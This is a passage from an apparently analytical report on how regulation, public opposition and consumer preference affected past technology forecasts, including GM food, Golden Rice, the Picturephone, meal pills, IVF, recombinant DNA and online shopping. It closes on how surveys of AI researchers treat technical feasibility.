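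The study measured attitudes, so it does not show that Vermonters bought more GM food. Purdue University's *Ag economists* explains that the Vermont survey asked how strongly people supported or opposed GM food, while the national one asked how concerned they were about it. Congress also overrode Vermont's law within weeks, and some large manufacturers had already put the labels on packets nationwide, so the comparison group saw them too. The study is decent evidence that the labels did not cause a panic, but the size of the fall in opposition is uncertain.

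### Why polls found more refusal, and what they can forecast

Noussair told the trade publication Just Food that opinion surveys capture a person "in the role of a voter, not in the role of a consumer." Someone may want GM farming stopped because they think it harms the countryside or gives seed companies too much power, yet see no point in giving up a packet of biscuits with GM ingredients. This is consistent, because one shopper's purchase changes almost nothing, whereas a ban would apply to everybody.

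People who refuse a product in a survey also give up nothing. In the French experiment, the people who refused the GM biscuits had mostly not wanted them very much. Ruffieux explains their refusal by how little they gave up. A forecaster should therefore expect more refusal where a close substitute sits on the same shelf, and less where people would have to go without.

American votes on labelling show that polls can also be wrong about voters. *Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!* lists three polls from 2013 to 2015 in which 89–93% of Americans supported mandatory labels. Yet voters rejected labelling measures in California in 2012, Washington State in 2013, and Oregon and Colorado in 2014. Some of these votes were very close, but none came near 90% in favour. By election day, voters had heard an expensive industry campaign about higher food prices, whereas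 the poll questions had not mentioned a cost.

Even so, anyone forecasting GM food sales in Europe in 1999 would have done better to rely on the hostile polls than on the Grenoble auction. The auction implied that a substantial minority would buy GM food at the usual price and many more at a discount. But almost none was on sale, because governments and retailers responded to public opinion before most shoppers could choose. Polls can be good evidence of what elected politicians and nervous firms will do, even though they are poor evidence of what individuals will buy. The same is probably true of polls on AI. Forecasters need to know who makes the decision and whether those decision-makers answer to voters or to customers.

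Regulators in the United States did not require a label on GM food unless it differed in nutrition or allergy risk, as *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* describes, and most consumers were barely aware that they were eating it. Opposition expressed in polls had few ways to affect soya, most of which became animal feed or oil. It mattered more for potatoes, because a few restaurant chains bought much of the crop.

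### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the case where the cause of delay is most disputed. It contains added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who led the work, announced it in 2000, and its supporters spoke of farmers growing it within a few years. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve planting, but a court there revoked the permit in April 2024.

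Potrykus blames regulation, which he said in 2010 had delayed the rice by more than ten years. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay over the previous decade, and they attributed the delay largely to opponents. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover replied that the rice had not been ready.

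The sequence of events supports Stone and Glover for the early years. The first version of golden rice contained very little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much came in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which led the work in the Philippines, reported that its plants yielded less than comparable local rice. Indian scientists later found that the inserted DNA in the line the breeders had been using had disrupted a gene the plant needs for normal growth. The institute had to start again with a different line.

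Regulation may have contributed to that setback. Authorities assess each insertion of DNA separately, and the tests are expensive, so developers pick one line early and put years of work into it. If approval had been cheaper, breeders could have field-tested several lines and dropped the bad one sooner. It is hard to say how many years this would have saved.

The regulatory delay is easier to see after 2017, when the institute applied for approval of the new line. Philippine authorities took nearly three years to approve it as food and did not allow planting until 2021. In Bangladesh, developers applied in 2017 and were still waiting years later.

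Direct action by opponents caused little of the delay before then. Protesters tore up one of several trial plots in the Philippines in 2013. The most effective step was the lawsuit that Greenpeace and a Filipino farmers' network brought after approval, which led to the 2024 ruling. The delay before about 2014 is best attributed mostly to technical problems and partly to testing rules, and the delay since 2017 mostly to regulation and the courts. Those who blame a single cause for the whole period usually assume that the rice was a finished product in 2000.

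Nobody knows whether the intended consumers of Golden Rice, people short of vitamin A, would want it. In the list compiled by Lusk and colleagues, American respondents said they would pay about 20% more for it than for ordinary rice, but they were not short of vitamin A and the purchase was hypothetical.

### The EU's rules on gene editing

Newer methods can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under the existing GM law. The European Commission proposed separate rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the member governments adopted them on 17 June 2026 as Regulation 2026/1388. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then the old GM rules cover these plants. In late 2026 the Commission was preparing the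 detailed procedures that the new system needs to operate.

The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like ordinary crops. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that these still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and that member states can prohibit their cultivation. Organic farmers may use neither kind. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform does not cover farm animals or microorganisms.

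A plant cannot qualify for category 1 if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). These two traits spread across the Americas, so the reform does not mean that Europe has accepted the crops it refused in 1998. Category 1 offers an easier route for other products, such as low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes, some of which benefit the shopper.

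Food from category 1 plants will carry no label, so shoppers will have no direct way to refuse it. Seed bags will carry one, however, and Calea Europeană's *Noi tehnici genomice* reports that this is meant to let businesses keep their supply chains free of gene-edited plants. Supermarkets could therefore still require suppliers to guarantee that their products contain none, as British chains did with GM ingredients in 1999. How many will do so is probably the largest uncertainty in any forecast of European planting after 2028.

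## Meal pills and videophones: products people did not want

Nobody could make a meal pill, yet meal pills and videophones are the standard examples of technologies that failed because people did not want them. No government banned either one and no protest movement fought them, so consumer preference can seem the only explanation left. The videophone is a better test of that explanation, since the American telephone company AT&T put one on sale in 1970 and almost nobody subscribed. But it is hard to tell how many of the people who stayed away disliked video calls, and how many balked at the price or had nobody to call.

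### Where the meal pill came from

Satirists joked about meal pills before anyone seriously predicted them. The food pills chapter of *Flying Cars and Food Pills* describes three satires that predate the newspaper column usually credited with the idea.

| Year | Author | What the author described | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1877 | James Payn | A lozenge containing a whole sheep | Satire |
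| 1879 | Edward Page Mitchell | A pastille that feeds a person for 18 to 25 days | Satirical story |
| 1887 | Anna Dodd | Pellets and bottled food sent through pneumatic tubes | Satire |
| 1893 | Mary Elizabeth Lease | A small phial that feeds a person for days | Newspaper prediction |
| 1894 | Marcellin Berthelot | Factory-made food, probably in tablets | Scientist's prediction |
| 1899 | Arthur Bird | Soup pills, meat pills and ice-cream pills | Comic utopia |

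Lease was a Kansas lawyer and an orator for the Populist Party. The American Press Association, which supplied newspapers with ready-made articles, asked 74 well-known people, including Lease, to describe America in a hundred years. She expected science to draw the "life force" of corn, wheat and fruit from the soil and put it in a phial, which would solve "the problems of cooks and cooking". Quartz's *Seven weird food predictions from the past* reasonably lists this as a drink. Lease also predicted Sunday excursions to the mountains of the moon, so it is hard to know how literally she meant her predictions.

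Popular histories have since credited Lease with inventing the food pill. The Last Word on Nothing's *On Food Pills And Legacy* traces most of these accounts to a 2012 column by Matt Novak, who writes about past visions of the future. Slate, Popular Mechanics and others then repeated the story. Lease wrote two paragraphs about food and apparently never returned to the subject. The retellings usually omit Dodd, a conservative who had described the pellets six years before Lease to ridicule socialism and the emancipation of women.

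In April 1894 Berthelot, one of the most famous chemists in the world, told a banquet of chemical manufacturers in Paris that by 2000 chemists would make food from the carbon in carbonic acid, the hydrogen in water and the nitrogen in air. The energy would come from shafts three or four kilometres deep. When a friend asked whether he was in earnest, he replied that he had never been more serious in his life, according to *The Year 2000*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that June, available on Papers Past.

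In an interview with McClure's Magazine later that year, he said that factories would make food "if it proves cheaper and better" than growing it. The meal he described, which Slate (2013) quotes, was a tablet of protein with portions of fat, balls of starch, and jars of spices and wine, not a dinner in a pill. An American newspaper column, the Ann Arbor District Library's *Threats Of Science*, turned this into tablets that would let a person carry two or three complete dinners in a vest pocket. Journalists seem to have added the idea of shrinking the meal, which is the impossible part.

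Bird's humorous book includes a forecast about demand. He imagined a company selling "Ready Digested Dinners" in 1999 and wrote that in 1899 such a company "would have proved a flat failure", because people still took time to eat. He expected a busier age to change what people wanted.

By the time of the 1933 world's fair in Chicago, whose slogan was "Science Finds — Industry Applies — Man Conforms", many people apparently expected the meal pill without wanting it. The food historian Warren Belasco, quoted in Gizmodo's *New Nutrition (1933)* (2010), thinks that most people hoped never to live on pills but presumed that later generations would. If he is right, they were aware of consumer preference but assumed it would not matter. This is a historian's reading of the mood rather than a survey result, and there were sceptics at the time.

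### Too heavy to be a pill

Fat is the most concentrated source of energy in food, at about 9 kilocalories per gram. An adult who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day would therefore have to swallow about 222 grams of pure fat to get them from pills. A large fish-oil capsule holds about a gram, so this would take about 222 capsules a day, and they would contain no protein.

A balanced diet weighs more, because carbohydrate and protein supply only about 4 kilocalories per gram. Flying Cars and Food Pills uses a diet that gets half its energy from carbohydrate, 30% from fat and 20% from protein. At that split, food supplying 2,000 kilocalories weighs about 417 grams, and fibre brings the total to roughly 450 grams, or one pound, before any water.

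Roger Adams, head of the chemistry department at the University of Illinois, made this objection in 1926, and Milton Bridges, a dietetics specialist at Columbia University, repeated it in 1936. Gizmodo's *Meal Pill Skeptic (1936)* reprints the news report, in which Bridges said that a pill could hold a meal's vitamins and minerals but never its calories. Two years later, an article about Marston Bogert, an eminent chemist also at Columbia, still described him as believing that a diet of a few capsules was "definitely in sight".

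The meal pill was therefore a mistaken feasibility forecast, and its absence from shops is not evidence of consumer taste. Faulk, in *The Enduring Appeal of a Meal in a Pill*, accepts that the pill is impossible but blames culture more. He argues that by the early 1970s Americans associated industrial food with pollution and had begun to prize fresh, local ingredients. This may well explain why people lost interest in the idea, but not why nobody sold a meal pill.

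Products that offered the convenience of a meal pill without its tiny size are a fairer test of what consumers wanted. Victorian Britons eagerly bought Liebig's Extract of Meat, even though the process removed the fat and protein and left almost no nutritional value. Carnation Instant Breakfast appeared in 1964, and Slimfast, Ensure and Soylent followed. Soylent's founder, Robert Rhinehart, estimated that a full day's supply would cost about $7, no more than fast food.

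These drinks have been on sale for six decades, so some people will pay to skip cooking. Faulk describes most customers as having a particular reason to buy them, such as dieting, bodybuilding or being too frail to cook. The share of meals that healthy people replace when they could easily have eaten would show whether people want to give up meals better than total sales, which also include drinks for hospital patients. The survival of kitchens and restaurants suggests that this share is small.

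Berthelot's forecast failed for a different reason. He had made it conditional on food made from air and water becoming cheaper than farmed food, which never happened. Chlorella, an alga that scientists in the 1950s hoped would feed a crowded world, had a similar problem, and most people never got the chance to refuse it. According to WGBH (2015), its promoters had underestimated both the cost of growing it and the amount of soya that farmers would produce.

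### AT&T's Picturephone

AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington that June. A three-minute call cost between $16 and $27, and customers had to book in advance. PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service* reports that about 70 people used the booths in the first six months.

An improved model went on sale for offices and homes in Pittsburgh in 1970. It had a black-and-white screen about five inches square and needed three pairs of telephone wires instead of one. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, AT&T officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. After a year there were 33 sets in Pittsburgh. By July 1974 there were five, and BizTech (2017) puts the national total only in the hundreds,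 mostly in Chicago. AT&T had spent about $500 million on development.

In *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of Bell Labs' magazine, the laboratory's executive vice president, Julius Molnar, predicted that Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before the end of the century. He also thought it would make many trips unnecessary and reduce the need for dense cities.

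Molnar wrote that most people, on first seeing the device, either imagined using it to show documents or worried about how they would look. He thought both reactions would fade with use. The designers included a button that replaced the user's picture with a pattern of bars, and noted that not wanting to be seen was "a frequent concern of housewives". As with the Segway and sidewalk law, the forecasters had considered the problem and judged it minor.

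Their best evidence was a trial at Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer, with 41 videophones in its Pittsburgh and New York offices. Bell Labs reported that the users were enthusiastic. But the trial tested a better service than the one AT&T went on to sell. Every Westinghouse user could call colleagues with sets in another city, whereas Pittsburgh's subscribers had no long-distance service. The ceremonial first call there was between the mayor and the chairman of Alcoa, an aluminium company, who was a block away.

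### Dislike or price

A. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager who became a professor of communication, wrote the best-known explanation of the failure. In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), he argued that seeing the other person added almost nothing to a telephone call for most people, and made the call worse for some. He thought technology and cost had little to do with the failure.

Noll also polled his lecture audiences by show of hands, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*. Some people wanted to see the other person on a call, but very few wanted to be seen. Several said they would pay extra to avoid video if it became standard.

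The answers are consistent, because a caller may like seeing the other person but dislike being seen. Suppose seeing a friend is worth 50 cents to her, but being seen bothers her as much as losing 60 cents would. She can truthfully say that she would like to see her friends and still turn down a video call, even if it were free.

Sales figures don't distinguish people who wouldn't subscribe to a videophone service at any price from people who value it at, say, $20 a month. Both groups would refuse it at $160, the monthly charge in 1970 according to The Verge Today, but the second would subscribe if the price fell far enough. BizTech blames the "huge costs" for driving away business customers, while Noll blames a lack of need. The figure of five subscribers in Pittsburgh is consistent with either explanation.

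Noll's polls are weak evidence for choosing between them. He asked for a public show of hands about a service people were not using, and his last question was about having video on every call, although the 1970 Picturephone let people choose whether to use video each time.

With few other users to call, subscribers also paid more per call. At $160 a month, someone who made a video call every working day paid about $7.60 per call, while someone who made one a week paid about $37. The United States had more than 100 million telephones, so even if AT&T had reached its 100,000 subscribers, fewer than one telephone in a thousand would have had video. An AI chatbot does not have this problem, because it can be useful even to its first user.

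Quality mattered too, and Noll's own evidence on this point counts against his conclusion. He wrote that AT&T's original market research had found that businesses needed visual communication, but mostly for graphics. The Picturephone was bad at graphics. Bell Labs admitted that typed text was barely legible, and the camera could not fit a whole typed page in its field of view. Fax machines later met the need for sending graphics.

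AT&T tried again in 1992 with a colour videophone that worked over one ordinary telephone line. It cost $1,499, and the company cut the price by $500 a year later but gave up by 1995, according to Digital Trends. The phone's failure after the price cut is only weak evidence that cost mattered less, because two relatives who wanted to see each other still had to spend about $2,000 between them. The phone also showed at most ten frames a second.

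### Why video calls spread later

As late as 2004, Wymbs and Schnaars titled their history of the videophone *On the persistence of lackluster demand*. Video calls then became common through programs such as Skype, FaceTime and Zoom, as several obstacles shrank together. People already owned a computer or telephone with a screen and a camera, so an extra call cost them almost nothing. Anyone they wanted to call could install the same free program. Faster connections and better compression improved the picture.

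The quality of videoconferencing improved a lot. In the W. P. Carey School of Business's *New attitudes, technology paint a brighter future for videoconferencing* (2008), an executive remembers an older office system as "stilted", with poor sound and video, while a researcher says of a newer one that "you can see a sweat bead on someone's forehead".

The first keen users of internet video had a strong reason to want it. Invention & Technology reported that it was popular among homesick expatriates in Silicon Valley, but described it as only a niche product. In 2020 the pandemic closed offices and schools. Noll had compared video calls with telephone calls, to which video adds little, but during the lockdowns people compared them with in-person meetings that they could not hold.

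These improvements would have made little difference if the main obstacle had been a general and lasting dislike of video. But some of the dislike was real. People still make voice calls on phones that can show video, and many switch their cameras off in meetings. Tastes may also have changed as people got used to being on camera, so the later success of video calling does not prove that a cheap, clear Picturephone would have sold in 1970.

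The obstacles reinforced one another, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to AT&T's missed forecast. A free set would have been little use with nobody to call, and a $160 set would still have been too expensive for most homes even if the network had been large.

### Automated homes and electronic newspapers

Ladies' Home Journal (December 1900) predicted electric dishwashers, choppers and mixers. It expected central kitchens to use them, and thought that buying one's own food and having one's own cook would become an extravagance. The machines arrived, but households put them in their own kitchens and kept cooking.

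Fully automated houses also failed to interest consumers, according to the writer Tom Forester. In a 1992 passage collected by Elon University, he described a series of unpopular "homes of the future" in the United States and Europe, but noted that the same public had bought microwaves, video recorders and answering machines. People seem to have wanted particular appliances more than a complete system. However, reactions to a demonstration house, like reactions to a free Segway ride, are poor evidence of demand because nobody has to decide whether to pay for the product.

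Electronic newspapers are a cleaner comparison because one country made an early version succeed. Videotex sent pages of news and other text over a telephone line to a screen in the home. AT&T's version failed, and according to an abstract of *Anatomy of a failure*, consumers showed little interest in paying for the equipment. The Japanese panels also attributed the electronic newspaper's failure to low need.

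In France, however, the videotex system Teletel was a major success. *From Information to Communication* points out that it used only technology that was also available in the countries where videotex had failed. The French telephone authority gave away the terminals, known as Minitels, which removed the cost of the equipment and created a large network of users. Many people used the system to exchange messages as well as to look things up. American households had refused to buy a terminal, but that did not mean they would refuse to read news on a screen.

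### What a failed product can show

When a product fails on the open market, too few people wanted it at that price and time. They may want it later, depending on why they refused it. Tang, a powdered orange drink, sold poorly until the astronaut John Glenn drank it in orbit in 1962. It then became popular because buyers came to associate it with spaceflight.

Forecasters can make the opposite mistake and assume that a product which failed once needs only a lower price to succeed. *Distance Multimedia* (2008) acknowledges that its writer's book had predicted mainstream videoconferencing by the end of the 1990s, just before the industry declined sharply. It would have been more useful to estimate how cheap the equipment had to be, how many other people had to own it, and when both conditions would be met.

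## Technologies that spread despite opposition

Nuclear power, supersonic airliners and GM food in Europe are the standard examples of technologies that fell short of forecasts because of regulation, opposition or public distaste. They became standard examples because something held them back, so they cannot show how often that happens. Estimating how often would also require counting the technologies that spread even though people condemned them or experts expected people to refuse them.

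The table uses made-up numbers and real examples to show how much the missing cases can matter. Suppose that 100 new technologies work. Forecasters expect regulators, protesters or buyers to strongly resist 30 of them, and they expect little resistance to the other 70.

| | Held back | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters expected strong resistance | 6 (supersonic airliners) | 24 (IVF, recombinant DNA, online shopping) |
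| Forecasters expected little resistance | 4 (nuclear power, GM food in Europe) | 66 (microwave ovens, video recorders) |

In this imaginary world, resistance holds back ten technologies in a hundred. Forecasters fail to expect it in four of those ten cases, but they wrongly expect it to hold back 24 technologies that spread, which is six times as many errors. The usual examples are all technologies that were held back, so someone who reads only about them sees the four misses and none of the 24 false alarms, and concludes that forecasters should expect more resistance. Even when a technology is held back, resistance may not be the main cause. Slower growth in electricity demand, for example, was a large part of why the nuclear forecasts were wrong.

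### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in the womb. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978.

Robert Edwards, the physiologist behind the work, had faced official refusals for more than fifteen years. In the early 1960s the director of the institute where he worked banned human IVF research there, according to the biographical article *Robert Edwards*. In 1969 Edwards and his colleagues published the first convincing evidence of human eggs fertilised in the laboratory, though only two of the 56 eggs showed the normal pattern. In 1971 he and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council, then the main British funder of medical research, for long-term support. According to *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and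 Patrick Steptoe support*, the Council declined on ethical grounds and kept to that policy throughout the 1970s. Edwards and Steptoe continued with private money.

Prominent scientists, including the Nobel laureates James Watson and Max Perutz, attacked research on in vitro fertilization (IVF). The US government stopped funding the research, and Congress considered outlawing it. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said that producing test-tube babies was against God's will. Time's *To Fool or Not with Mother Nature* reported that when Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born, the British MP Leo Abse said the issue was "how far we play God".

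Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults less than two weeks after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization. Kiefer reports in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. 53% said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child, and 36% said they would not.

People often say that public horror at IVF gave way to approval once a healthy baby was born. Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* disputes this, saying the public approved from the start. The Center is an advocacy group, and it objects to the story because others use it to argue that people will get used to cloning too. The Harris and Gallup polls cannot settle the matter because their questions differed. Harris asked about God's will, while Gallup offered a reason for each answer, that IVF was unnatural or that it would let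 childless couples have a child. Australian pollsters did repeat a question, and *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose modestly, from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. The condemnation by bishops, politicians and eminent scientists seems to have been a poor guide to what most people thought by the time the treatment existed.

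The rules that followed regulated IVF without stopping it. In Britain a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing system in 1984. Opponents nearly got a much harsher law in February 1985, when the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban research on human embryos, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 then created a licensing authority and allowed research on embryos for up to 14 days.

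The United States never set up a national licensing system for IVF. Forty years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, it was still withholding federal funds from this kind of research, according to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*. Withholding funds did not stop private clinics from treating anyone who could pay.

Unlike the Segway, IVF had many users to defend it by the time its American opponents won a major legal victory. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics stopped treatment. Within three weeks the state legislature, which had banned nearly all abortions, passed a law to protect the clinics.

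IVF had produced 10 to 13 million babies worldwide by 2018 and 13 to 17 million by 2024, according to *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025). In Australia, which subsidises the treatment, it accounts for one birth in 16. Elsewhere, the main limit appears to be cost, since IVF needs skilled staff, drugs and expensive laboratories.

### Recombinant DNA

*The Futurists*, a Time essay on professional forecasters, reported that biologists in 1966 expected to be able to change the information in DNA before the end of the century. Researchers in California did so only seven years later, in 1973, when they joined pieces of DNA from different sources and had bacteria copy the result, a technique called recombinant DNA.

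Scientists in the field were the first to call for a halt. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. The committee feared that altered bacteria might escape and infect people. The moratorium was voluntary, and researchers appear to have kept to it.

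About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but that a few experiments should stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines that bound only the researchers it funded.

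Public opposition arose that summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the moderately risky class of experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, and in July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier work, which it later extended. It also appointed a review board of residents with no stake in the research. The board spent months questioning experts on both sides and recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The council agreed in February, ending the halt after about seven months.

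Congress considered several bills to regulate the research and passed none. Meanwhile no one had traced an illness to the technique, and tests suggested that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria could not colonize the human gut. NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval. American regulators approved insulin made by altered bacteria in 1982. Around the same time Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, set up in Cambridge, under the city's own ordinance.

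The episode involved nearly everything that critics accuse forecasters of overlooking, including a moratorium, binding rules and a hostile city government. Together these caused a delay of a few years at most. The precautions were adjustable, so the authorities could loosen them when the estimated danger fell, without having to repeal a ban.

### Shopping from home

IVF and recombinant DNA overcame moral and safety objections. Online shopping is a case where experts simply predicted that people would not want it.

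Time's 1966 essay imagined a housewife in 2000 calling the supermarket on a video phone to examine the grapefruit. It reported approvingly that sceptical futurists were sure remote shopping would flop, though it was "entirely feasible", because they thought women liked to get out of the house, handle the goods and change their minds. "Not everything that is possible will happen—unless people want it," Time added. The sceptics were wrong, even though they had separated feasibility from deployment and asked about demand, as critics of technology forecasts recommend.

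Online sales were 0.8% to 1.0% of American retail sales during 2000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), so anyone scoring the sceptics' forecast at its own horizon would have marked it correct. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had reached 17.1%, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) puts the quarter's online sales at $340.2 billion. Shops still make more than four fifths of all sales, so the sceptics were right that many people like to go out and handle things. But they wrongly assumed that a preference many shoppers have for some goods would determine how people bought all goods.

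Terry Hiller, a later sceptic of electronic shopping, doubted both the demand and the deliveries. He wrote in *The Futurist* in December 1983 that package services were not structured for the huge increase in traffic that electronic shopping would bring (Gizmodo, *Electronic Shopping (1983)*). That was a reasonable description of delivery firms at the time, but they had no reason to expand until there were more orders to deliver.

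### Juma's account

The best-known recent history of such disputes is *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) by Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation at Harvard. According to its abstract, people usually frame their objections as worries about morals, health or the environment, but economic and social concerns often lie behind them.

People resist technologies because they expect to lose income, identity, worldview or power, not because the technologies are new or the people are ignorant, he told Spooner in *When people become innovation's greatest threats*. Resistance grows when the benefits seem likely to go to a few people while the risks fall on many, and when the harm would be immediate but the benefits delayed. Presenting scientific evidence can increase resistance if it doesn't address the expected loss. He recommends giving the people affected a share in the benefits. He gave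 the example of mobile phones in Africa, where people worried less that the phones caused cancer as they found them useful.

This theory explains why people resist better than it explains when they win. "Loss" is so broad a term that it applies to nearly every new technology, including the successful ones. Treacy notes in *Innovation and Its Enemies* that musicians lost work to recorded sound and secured bans on it. Recorded sound spread anyway. IVF also spread, although it threatened the worldview of the Catholic Church, a large and well-organised opponent. The theory's claim about who gains and who bears the risk is more useful, because a forecaster can check it in advance.

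### Bauer's comparison

In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology* (1995), the social psychologist Martin Bauer asked why three technologies of the same period met such different receptions. He judged resistance strongest against nuclear power, weaker against biotechnology, and weakest against information technology.

Bauer points first to the choices each technology offers. A country decides whether to have nuclear power and, to a lesser extent, how much. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening their finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and it never produced any power. A country can't hold a similar referendum on computers, because people and firms decide separately whether to buy them and how to use them. Bauer thinks these many small choices disperse resistance and may stop it from becoming a movement.

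Nuclear power and computers also pose different dangers. A reactor accident is unlikely but could do enormous harm, whereas computers do small harms, such as strained wrists, to many people. Bauer argues that the public responds more to how large a danger is, and whether anyone can control it, than to how likely it is. Nuclear power also needs far more capital, which by 1990 had concentrated it at 423 sites in 24 countries. It began as a secretive state enterprise, which made it a political issue from the start.

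Nuclear power differs from the other technologies on every one of these criteria, as Bauer says, so this single case cannot show which criteria mattered. The ranking also dates from 1995. Bauer called biotechnology "the great unknown", and the largest European dispute over GM food began a few years later.

Bauer also observes that public controversy in Europe began about 20 years after the first commercial use of nuclear power, 12 to 15 years after that of information technology, and 8 to 10 years after that of biotechnology. A first decade without controversy is therefore weak evidence that a technology will stay uncontroversial. He compares resistance to acute pain, which signals that something is wrong and may lead to a better design. Recombinant DNA fits this comparison well, because the researchers changed how they worked and carried on. A table with only "held back" and "spread" leaves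 out this outcome.

### Testing the differences

Juma's and Bauer's accounts, together with the usual explanations, suggest five conditions under which resistance might succeed. The table applies these conditions to six cases, starting with three technologies that were held back and ending with three that were not.

| Case | Clear benefit to the user | Few large sites or buyers | Close substitute | Dramatic accident beforehand | Risk to people who did not gain |
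|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GM food in Europe | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| IVF | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Recombinant DNA research | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Online shopping | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Each condition except the accident predicts the outcome correctly in five of the six cases. A column filled in by tossing a coin would do that well only 11% of the time. The four columns are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the conditions tend to occur together. A large plant, for example, usually has neighbours who bear its risk. Several entries are also debatable, and it is easy to settle them in favour of a theory when the outcome is already known.

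Two exceptions to this pattern are more informative than the cases that fit it. Supersonic flight had an obvious benefit for passengers, but its sonic booms would have disturbed far more people than would have bought tickets. A benefit to users seems to protect a technology only when it has many users or harms few other people. Online shopping had the easiest substitute of all, ordinary shops, but it still spread. A substitute makes a technology easy to refuse, but people also need a reason to refuse it.

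Recombinant DNA is the most instructive exception because it spread even though two of the five conditions, few large sites and risk to other people, favoured its opponents. The work took place in a few laboratories, depended heavily on one funder and put neighbours at risk for experiments that had not yet cured anyone. It probably survived because the feared infections never came and because the precautions were cheap compared with the value of the research. Moving an experiment to a sealed room costs far less than rebuilding a half-finished reactor to a new standard.

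None of the three technologies that were held back was first set back by an accident. The Three Mile Island accident came after American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, and GM food lost its place in British supermarkets without any confirmed injury. These cases don't show what an early disaster would do, and the effect could be large. Some doctors in 1978 doubted that IVF could produce a normal baby. If Louise Brown had been born seriously ill, the bill that failed in 1985 might well have passed years earlier.

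These features of a technology do not alone determine whether it spreads. The same GM seeds spread across the Americas but hardly at all in Europe, where different people made the decisions.

### Why these cases give no base rate

The table includes three technologies that were held back and three that spread by design, so its 50% rate doesn't measure how often opposition succeeds. Most of the main cases in Juma's book spread. Bates (2016) lists the nine as coffee, printing the Koran, margarine, farm machinery, alternating current, refrigeration, recorded sound, transgenic crops and a fast-growing GM salmon. At least the first seven (78%) eventually spread very widely. Even if Juma had drawn the nine at random, the true share of opposed technologies that spread widely could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. But he chose them because they made good histories of resistance, and a technology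 that opponents killed early would have left much less history to write about.

A few chosen cases can still disprove a general claim. IVF shows that condemnation by churches, politicians and leading scientists does not always stop a technology, while Zwentendorf shows that resistance can succeed. Estimating how often opposition succeeds would require a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every technology that a majority opposed in polls during the 1970s.

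The scorers would also need to record delays. Margarine counts as a success on any such list, but the United States taxed it from 1886 to 1950 to protect butter, and Wisconsin banned yellow margarine until 1967. A forecast in 1886 that Americans would soon be free to buy it cheap and yellow everywhere would have been wrong for 81 years.

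## What AI forecasts assume about regulation and demand

Most well-known AI forecasts predict when something will become technically possible. Their dates support different conclusions depending on whether the forecaster accounted for regulation, public opposition and consumer preference, stated a condition that excluded them, or didn't mention them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks, as well as when machines would outperform people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* defines a "feasible" task as something one of the best-funded laboratories could do within a year if it chose to. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. The paper also says that AI researchers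 may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI, which is a good reason to ask them only about technical feasibility.

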